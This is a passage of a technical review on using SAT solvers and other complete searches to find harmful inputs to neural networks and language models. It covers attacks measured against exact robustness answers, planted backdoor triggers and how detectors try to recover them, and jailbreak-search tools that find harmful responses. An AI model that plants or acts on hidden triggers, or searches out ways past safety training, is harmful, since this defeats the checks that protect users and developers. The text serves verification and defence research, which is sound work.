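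Larger models would need even larger formulas. Georganas and colleagues also measured a ternary version of a model with 235 billion weights, of which 34% were zero. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but the formula would need all of them because the prompt determines which ones the model uses. The formula would have about 130 times as many additions per token as the one for the two-billion-weight model.

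### Attention, normalization and generated text

A transformer also multiplies pairs of variable numbers, which the additions above leave out. In attention, each head compares each token with itself and every earlier token by multiplying two lists of 128 numbers entry by entry, then uses the results to weight another list of 128 numbers. With 20 heads and 30 layers, this takes 153,600 multiplications for each pair of tokens. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 such pairs, which gives about 780 million multiplications.

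Multiplying two variable eight-bit numbers and adding the product to a total takes about 450 gates, so attention adds 1 to 1.4 trillion clauses, compared with 18 to 48 trillion for the ternary weights. But the number of clauses for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, and at 2,000 tokens it would be about the same as for the weights. The estimate for attention is probably too low, because only the inputs of the ternary matrices use the eight-bit format, and attention normally uses more precise numbers.

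Normalization uses squares, a square root and divisions to rescale each token's numbers by a measure of their overall size. Normalization, the model's squared activation function and the conversion to eight bits together add one to two million operations per token. Even at 1,000 gates each, these would enlarge the formula by only a few percent. Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores into weights with exponentials and a division. These operations add few clauses but are hard for a solver to handle, for the same reason that multiplication circuits are.

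To generate text, the model computes a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, chooses a token and adds it to the input. Computing the scores takes another 328 million weights, which are not ternary. One third-party version of the model, *bitnet kv260 weights*, stores these weights as eight-bit whole numbers. At that precision, encoding the score calculation takes 160 to 210 billion clauses for each generated token.

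| Part | Clauses for a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer |
|---|---|
| Ternary weights | 27 to 72 trillion |
| Output scores | 8 to 11 trillion |
| Attention products | 2 to 3 trillion |
| Total | roughly 40 to 85 trillion |

This assumes that the model always chooses the token with the highest score. Deployed models often choose tokens at random, according to their probabilities. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the model can answer any prompt with almost any text, and checking whether it can ever produce a particular text is pointless. The query would have to test whether the text's probability exceeds some limit, which turns a search problem into a counting problem for every prompt.

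### Satisfiability of transformers

A formula also needs a maximum prompt length. Without one, the search may be impossible in principle. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which here are transformers that either accept or reject an input. They proved that, for a type of encoder common in theoretical work, it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts at least one input, which means that no program can answer this question correctly for every encoder of that type.

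Sälzer and colleagues base their proof on a tiling puzzle. The rules set which tiles may be next to each other and which may be above each other, and the goal is to fill a triangle of any size that starts and ends with given tiles. No program can decide for every set of rules whether a solution exists. An input such as ABCDEF represents a triangle with A in the first row, B and C in the second, and D, E and F in the third. For any set of rules, they build a four-layer encoder that computes each tile's row and column. One attention head attends to the next tile and another attends to the tile below. The encoder accepts correct tilings and nothing else, so it accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

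If inputs have a maximum length, a program can in principle try them all. The problem is then NP-complete, like SAT, if one measures its difficulty against that length, but NEXPTIME-complete if one measures it against the number of binary digits needed to write the length, which is only 20 for a million tokens. NEXPTIME-complete problems are much harder, and even checking a proposed solution to one can take exponential time.

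Fixed-width numbers, which real models use, also make the problem decidable. An encoder with limited precision cannot distinguish all very long inputs, so one can cut out stretches that don't affect the result. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard in general. The hardness proofs rely on hardmax, which restricts attention to the positions with the highest score, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proofs also hold for softmax.

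*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger hardness result for transformers in which each head selects a single position and may be limited to earlier or later ones. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, or whether two of them are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it takes an exponential amount of memory. A transformer of this kind whose size is polynomial in N can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits when N = 10. The shortest input it accepts can therefore be far too long to write down.

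*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates transformers to weighted automata, a simpler type of machine with well-understood algorithms. The computation required grows exponentially, which the paper gives as the reason this kind of verification has not reached practical language models.

Deployed models have a maximum input length, so the bounded result applies to them. Under that result, searching for a harmful prompt is in the same complexity class as searching for a harmful input to a BNN. The theory therefore gives no special reason to think the method can't be extended to language models. The more immediate obstacle is the size of the formula.

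### Defining the forbidden behaviour

Even if the formula were much smaller, someone would still have to write the behaviour predicate. For a traffic-sign classifier, it can be as simple as "the label is not stop sign". "The text is harmful" has no comparable definition, because harm depends on what the text means, who reads it and what they already know.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier for language model outputs and notes that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification". Every evaluation therefore uses a program, which the paper calls an oracle, to decide which responses count as violations. An oracle may search for a string, analyse code, or run a classifier or another language model. The verifier's guarantee then applies to the oracle's definition of harm.

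BEAVER runs its oracle on finished responses, so the oracle can be any program that always gives the same answer for the same text. A SAT solver has to work backwards from the forbidden output to the prompt, so the formula has to include the classifier. If the classifier were as large as the ternary model above, reading a 50-token answer would add another 9 to 24 trillion clauses.

If the classifier misses some harmful texts, the solver can return UNSAT even though the model produces one of them. A low error rate on test data gives little reassurance, because the solver covers every answer the model could give, including ones unlike anything in the test data. False alarms are easier to notice. If the classifier flags a harmless text, the solver may return a prompt that produces it, and a person can read the text and exclude it. But there may be far too many false alarms to exclude one by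 one.

Some forbidden behaviours are much easier to define. Suppose the model must never output a certain ten-token password. Each token takes 17 bits, so comparing ten tokens with the password takes 169 AND gates. In a 50-token answer, the password can start at any of 41 positions, so the predicate needs about 7,000 gates. It must also cover other ways of splitting the same characters into tokens, but the predicate is still tiny compared with the model.

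Tool calls are another good candidate. When a language model uses a tool, such as a program that deletes files or sends payments, it writes the tool's name and settings in a fixed format. A predicate can check for a given tool name or for a payment above a given amount. Such predicates cover some of the most consequential things a model can do, without anyone having to define harmful text. But it is again hard to express whether a permitted payment serves a fraudulent purpose.

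### Solver-checked circuits and programs

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have worked on verifying transformers only "sparingly so far". Much of the work proves that small changes to a model's internal numbers cannot alter its answer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does this for changes to the vectors that represent the input. But a prompt can change only by whole tokens, and the paper acknowledges that its practical value for text may be limited.

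Another approach is to verify only a small part of a model that performs a particular task. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit, though it is made of ordinary network components, not logic gates. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The circuit's task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

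The search for a suitable circuit in the trained model failed. In the last of three attempts, a circuit with 17 connections chose the right mark for 511 of 512 new prompts. In a similar task with brackets, the circuit that got all 512 right contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. The products in attention also made direct translation impractical.

Somani therefore changed the model to make it easier to verify:

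1. Sparsemax, which consists of straight-line pieces, replaced softmax, and a similarly simple function replaced the original activation function.
2. Further training removed the normalization steps with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text.
3. Short programs replaced the attention heads in the circuit. They choose where to look from the tokens and their positions alone, which avoids the products that select positions.
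4. A final round of training adjusted only the weights attached to these programs.

The resulting circuit has three connections, which lead from the input to the first feed-forward step, from that step to one of the programs, and from that program to the output. Somani verified four properties for 1,280 listed prompts. The circuit always chooses the right mark, and irrelevant changes to the content do not affect its choice. Each connection is necessary for 640 of the prompts. Changing every number in the circuit's last internal vector by up to 0.01 cannot alter the choice.

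The whole check took 67 seconds, and the solver spent no measurable time searching. Once the prompt is fixed, the first three properties reduce to exact arithmetic and comparisons. Somani notes that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the right answers. The exact method contributes more to the last property, which covers infinitely many small changes.

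The proof covers the choice between two quotation marks in the modified model. It does not cover the original model, the rest of the vocabulary or other prompts, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. The model also has another way to do the task. Before the programs replaced two of its attention heads, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right with those heads disabled. A proof about one component can therefore fail to establish what the whole model does, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to rule out a behaviour.

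*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a network and one of its circuits, given the same input, produce outputs that differ by at most a set amount throughout a region around chosen inputs. This connects the circuit's behavior to that of the whole network, but the verifier has to handle the whole network to prove it. The experiments used image networks.

One could also verify only the last few layers and let the solver assign any values to their input activations. An UNSAT result would then rule out the forbidden output for every prompt. But the last layers must be able to produce every token, so for most forbidden outputs the solver would find activations that produce them. This would not show whether any prompt leads to those activations.

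In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verified programs instead of networks. The programs were written in C-RASP, a small language based on counting that can describe many of the tasks transformers can learn. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the text if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the final counts are equal.

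Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into input for Kind 2, an existing model checker. Kind 2 can then prove that two programs accept exactly the same inputs, or return an input on which they differ. In one test, the tool had 300 seconds to find a simple program equivalent to a given one and prove the equivalence. It succeeded for 15 of 18 small formal languages.

These proofs cover inputs of every length, which a single SAT query cannot do. But the problem is undecidable in general, so the checker cannot settle every case. The tool also learns its programs from labelled examples instead of extracting them from a trained transformer, so the proofs do not apply to any existing model. Applying them to a transformer would require a proof that it agrees with the program, as with any stand-in for a network.

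### Limiting the prompts

If a model accepts only a few thousand prompts, one can run it on all of them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a four-layer model that plans how to manufacture a part. Six features describe the part, giving 7,840 possible inputs, and the model's vocabulary has 53 tokens.

For each input they tested, Spieker and colleagues followed every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and added up the probabilities of the finished plans. Skipping the other tokens leaves some of the probability unexplored, so the result is a range. If 4% of the probability leads to plans with steps in the wrong order and 6% is unexplored, the true probability of a wrong order is between 4% and 10%. A lower limit above zero proves that the model can make the error, but if the lower limit is zero, an unexplored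 plan may still contain it.

This revealed risks that ordinary testing missed. One version of the model gave the right plan for every test input when it always chose the most likely token. But more than 9% of its probability went to other outputs, which could appear if the model sampled tokens instead.

BEAVER applies a similar method to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time. It always extends the most likely unfinished response and runs the oracle on each finished one. The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the finished responses that passed, and at most that total plus the probability of the unfinished ones. Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random sampling did with the same budget.

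Both methods run the model instead of translating it into a formula, so they can handle much larger models than a SAT solver can. Their weakness is that there are too many prompts to check one by one. BEAVER's result for one prompt proves nothing about any other, although Wadhwa and colleagues also test random samples of prompts to estimate how many are risky.

Limiting the prompts to a template doesn't help a SAT solver much. A template with 20 blanks and two options for each allows about a million prompts, few enough to run them all. With 40 blanks, there are about a trillion, too many to run on most budgets. The solver would have only 40 free bits, but the formula would be almost as large as before, because nearly every value the model computes after the first blank can depend on how the blanks are filled. For a template like this, running the model on as many prompts as possible is currently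 better than using a solver.

### A small network for one decision

The most practical way to use complete search with a language model is probably to verify a separate small network that makes one narrow decision. For example, a logic gate network could check every payment that the language model requests. It would take a few dozen bits encoding the amount, the type of recipient and the user's permissions, and output one bit that allows or blocks the payment.

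A solver could then search for an allowed payment above the user's limit. With two copies of the network in the formula, it could also search for cases where raising the amount turns a refusal into an approval. Kresse and colleagues checked such properties on networks with up to 900 gates, although some of their queries timed out. An UNSAT answer would hold for any prompt an attacker gives the language model.

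The proof depends on the input bits being correct. If the language model determines whether the recipient is trusted, an attacker can write text that makes it output the wrong value. This information should therefore come from a database or another source that the model cannot change. The model must also have no other way to make payments.

Such a network is worth training only if the decision has to be learned from data, as in fraud detection. For a fixed spending limit, a one-line rule is easier to write and check than a network. A designer can also combine the two, using fixed rules for what must never happen and a learned network for the remaining cases.

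## What a complete search adds to red-teaming

A harmful input proves that a network fails, whether a person, an automated attack or a solver found it. When no harmful input is found, only a complete search proves that the set of inputs being searched contains none.

| Outcome | What follows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An attack finds a harmful input | The network fails on that input | The predicate may flag a harmless input |
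| An attack finds nothing | Only that this attack failed | It may have missed harmful inputs |
| n random trials produce no failure | The failure rate is probably below 3/n | Inputs in use may differ from the trials |
| A solver returns UNSAT | No input in the domain satisfies the predicate | The domain, predicate or translation may be wrong |
| A solver times out | Nothing about harmful inputs it has not yet reached | Everything is still open |

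An UNSAT answer would add little to a failed attack if attacks rarely missed harmful inputs. Measuring how much attacks miss requires comparing their results with exact answers, which are available for small networks.

### Attacks compared with exact answers

Jia and Rinard ran a gradient attack and their solver on the same binarized networks. The attack changes an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. The solver computes this figure exactly, whereas an attack can only give an upper limit.

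Gradient attacks are at a disadvantage on BNNs because a neuron's output jumps between two values, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Both training and attacks have to use a substitute gradient. Jia and Rinard tried several substitutes on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but some permitted change leads to a wrong label. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of vulnerable images that the attack missed.

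| Substitute gradient | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off outside a fixed range | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 48% |
| Smooth | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 43% |
| Smooth, adjusted during training | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 31% |
| The same, with solver-found images added to training | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

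The attack made the network in the first row look twice as robust as it was. The gap is much smaller in the last row, partly because the attacks improved and partly because each row is a separately trained network, and the later ones had fewer vulnerable images to miss. In a test on a single smaller network, where only the attack changed, switching to the smooth gradient raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

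With changes of up to 0.3, the attack still missed about half of the vulnerable images for the smaller MNIST network, although the network's training used the better, adjusted gradient. The network's accuracy was 80.70% under attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 66.42%. Across the eight BNNs in the main comparison, the attack missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images.

Ordinary networks have this problem too. In published results for an MNIST network of the same design, 92.05% of images were still classified correctly under attack, but 80.68% were proved robust. Unfinished queries account for only 1.02 points of that difference. All these results come from one type of attack, and a stronger combination of attacks would miss fewer images, but the exact answers were needed to find out how many this one missed.

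Jia and Rinard also gave the solver images on which the attack had failed and added the harmful versions it found to the training data. Exact robust accuracy rose from 20.08% to 22.55% (last row of the table).

### Recovering planted triggers from language models

No solver can give exact answers for a language model, so researchers plant a known behaviour and test whether a search can recover its trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, the organisers trained a language model to produce 100 harmful target strings, each in response to ten different trigger texts. Participants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

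In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report two scores for the winning team, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The team scored 0.987 for how closely the model's output matched the target when given the team's triggers, but only 0.167 for how closely those triggers resembled the planted ones. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on the second measure.

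The team could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but the texts that did so were unrelated to the planted triggers. An optimizer that started from a planted trigger could often find a nearby text that forced the target more strongly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful behaviour.

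This limits what even a complete search could achieve. A list of every harmful input would contain the planted triggers, but also a huge number of accidental ones, and nothing in the list would show which were planted. This is a problem for finding out who tampered with a model, which requires the planted trigger, but not for deciding whether the model is safe to use, where any trigger is enough.

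Later work has made progress on easier versions of the problem. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches a broad class of trigger templates using only a model's outputs, and reports almost perfect results across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested trigger recovery on small language models that classify text. Several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings, but did far worse than the paper's new method on a three-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, one can try every one-token trigger, but there are about 2 × 10^15 three-token triggers.

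Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorized training examples from the model, then looks for recurring text that could be a trigger. In tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, a much better result than competing methods achieved. However, the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

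Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that turns hostile when a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. These phrases could still help a person guess the trigger, even though they don't demonstrate a failure.

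Broader assessments are less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some techniques could flag tampered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They call searching for the trigger arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but describe large language models as an unsolved problem. They also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit like planted ones.

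Participants in the 2023 competition knew every target string, which a real defender would not. Maloyan and colleagues also point to cryptographic research on backdoors that no efficient search can find, though so far these exist only for simple models. A SAT solver would have no advantage against these backdoors. It would face the same difficulty as with hash functions and would probably time out.

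### Searching the responses to one prompt

Deployed language models usually choose tokens at random, so one prompt can have many possible responses. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) defines a "jailbreak oracle" for this case. Given a model, a prompt, a rule for choosing tokens and a judge that recognises harmful responses, the oracle determines whether any harmful response has a probability above a set limit. If one does, the oracle answers "Sat" and supplies the response. Otherwise it answers "Unsat".

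The limit depends on length, because every long text has a tiny probability. In the main tests, the limit was one ten-thousandth of the average probability of a response of the same length. The researchers' program, BOA, first samples ten responses. If none is harmful, it explores possible continuations, starting with those that look most likely to lead to a harmful response. BOA had ten minutes for each of 128 prompts. The table compares BOA with random sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

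| Model | Found by random sampling | Found by BOA | BOA timed out | BOA finished and found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11.7% | 24.2% | 69.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 10.9% | 13.3% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

On the smaller model, the guided search found twice as many failures as random sampling, but it ruled out failures for only eight of the 128 prompts. It did better on the larger model, which had fewer candidate tokens at each step and gave shorter refusals, so there was less to search.

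Even these negative answers are weaker than UNSAT from a SAT solver. To save time, BOA considers only the 512 most probable tokens at each step. Lin and colleagues describe "Unsat" as definitive only within the search conducted. BOA's "Unsat" also covers only one prompt, whereas a Boolean query covers every input in its domain.

The answer can also change with the rule for choosing tokens, so a proof for one rule may not apply to another. The smaller Llama model's default rule excludes very improbable tokens. When Lin and colleagues allowed a fixed number of the most probable tokens, even if some were very improbable, BOA found harmful responses for more than 90% of the prompts.

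The search is already useful for judging other tests. One set of attack prompts against Qwen 3 seemed to work 13.3% of the time when the model always chose its most probable token. BOA found harmful responses to 46.9% of the same prompts. An evaluator who checked only one response per prompt would have missed most of the prompts that can succeed.

### What failure-free trials show

Random testing can support a claim about frequency. If a network fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials with probability (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

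p = 3/n

so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule also applies to tests of detectors. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, and for such a small n the exact formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 21%.

Suppose that a network fails on one input in a billion. A million trials would almost certainly find no failures, and the rule would then give a limit of three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. That would take 50 minutes at a million trials per second, which is realistic for a small Boolean network, or 35 days at a thousand per second. Even then, a service that answers a billion queries a day could fail about once a day.

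In a domain of 100 free bits, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to about 10^21 harmful inputs. A SAT solver needs to find only one of them, and a model counter can estimate their number without waiting for a random trial to hit one. In tests of the counting tool NPAQ, formulas with few solutions took about as long as those with many, which suggests that rarity doesn't slow the counting, whereas random testing needs ten times as many trials when the failure rate is ten times lower.

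Sampling, though, has the major advantage that it only requires running the network, so it works on models of any size and with inputs from actual use. Counting is not currently feasible for language models.

### Estimating rare failures without a formula

Other methods try to estimate how often rare failures occur with far fewer trials than the 3/n rule requires. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often the model would rank a given token highest on random inputs from a specified distribution. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

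One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails exactly when the first token is a particular token with a probability of one in a million. If the tester draws that token half the time, half the trials fail. Weighting each failure by two in a million brings the average back to the correct value of one in a million.

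Importance sampling works only if the search finds some failures, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that use the model's internal activations. One of these splits the final activation vector of each sample into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. In the experiments, both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

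Wu and Hilton give an example in which finding a failure is much harder than estimating its probability. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the outputs as random gives a probability of 2^-256. However, because the estimate assumes randomness, it would barely change if someone had altered the model to produce that hash on one secret input.

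In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on similar small models. They confirmed that importance sampling often finds no failure for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. They also found that combining parts of internal vectors tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the parts are not independent.

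The newer method divides a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, given the stage before, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, but the tester can measure each stage with a modest number of samples. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer.

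Larger models need a different approach because their failures are whole responses instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular query. It uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

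They also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, always the most probable token | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

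These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once, even if the tested model never misbehaved. The large differences between the models suggest that such errors do not fully explain the figures, but those in the second column are probably somewhat too high.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how the worst case grows with the number of queries. They measured the probability of a harmful response to each query in a small test set. The highest probabilities rise along a straight line, on a suitable scale, as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. They used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within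 a factor of ten of the actual value.

This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The forecast also works only if the sample contains some sign of the danger. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret password, the other queries may give no hint of it, and the line will predict a safe deployment. If the network is small enough to translate, a complete search would check every input in the domain, including the password.

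### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proofs. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet human-written requirements, and that this is the only way to guarantee control over them. They expect AI to do most of the work of finding the proofs. Since a simple program can check a proof, nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

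In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more detailed framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

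Andrew Dickson replied in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply only to a model of the world. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve biology, human behaviour and other systems too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure their current state well enough to apply a proof. Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, had already listed modelling the environment and writing specifications among the main challenges for verified AI, in a paper with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry.

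The two sides disagree more about what one can usefully write down than about proofs. Boolean search illustrates this on a small scale. The solver and its certificate serve as the verifier, the behaviour predicate is the specification, and the only world model is the input domain. This works well for a payment limit, which concerns only the network's own bits. A ban on helping fraudsters would require a model of fraudsters, which a faster solver would not provide.

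Progress in AI strengthens the case for proofs but does not answer Dickson's main objection. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems and write specialized SAT solvers cheaply. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work is deciding what to prove.

Proof also has a limit, since it is feasible only for some models. Gokavarapu and colleagues describe a choice between using only those models and accepting that some cases will stay unproved. Designers who train sparse BNNs with low thresholds have chosen to restrict their models, while developers of large language models have in effect accepted unproved cases.

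### Does the existence of a harmful input matter?

A more basic objection is that almost every network has some harmful input, so checking whether one exists is a waste of effort. On this view, a tester should ask how often harmful inputs occur and whether anyone would plausibly send them. Jones and colleagues make the related point that optimizing prompts to find bad behaviour may turn up cases too rare to occur in practice and may also miss cases that matter.

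For unrestricted text, the objection is largely right. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10^511 possible 100-token prompts. Even if each had only a one in 10^400 chance of producing a particular output, we would expect about 10^111 of them to produce it. The 2023 competition also supports the objection, since the winners could force nearly every target they were given. The developers would have learned very little from a solver that took years to find one more such prompt.

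The objection fails for many narrower queries. Jia and Rinard's solver proved that, for 91.68% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.1 would make their larger network misclassify the image. Several of the logic gate networks described earlier had no fairness violations above a certain level of confidence. In these cases, nobody knew in advance whether a violating input existed, and often none did.

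One can also restrict the query to plausible inputs. The domain can exclude impossible combinations of features, or allow changes only to the bits an attacker could control. Repeating the query with a wider domain each time finds the smallest change that causes a failure, which is more informative than a single yes or no. This restriction requires writing plausibility as a Boolean condition, which is easy for a form with fixed fields but hard for a photograph.

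The frequency of harmful inputs is the right measure for accidental failures, but not for attacks. If an attacker has to search for a harmful input, how hard the search is matters more than how many such inputs exist. Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, so the trigger is dangerous even if it is the only harmful input in the domain and no random test or gradient attack would ever find it.
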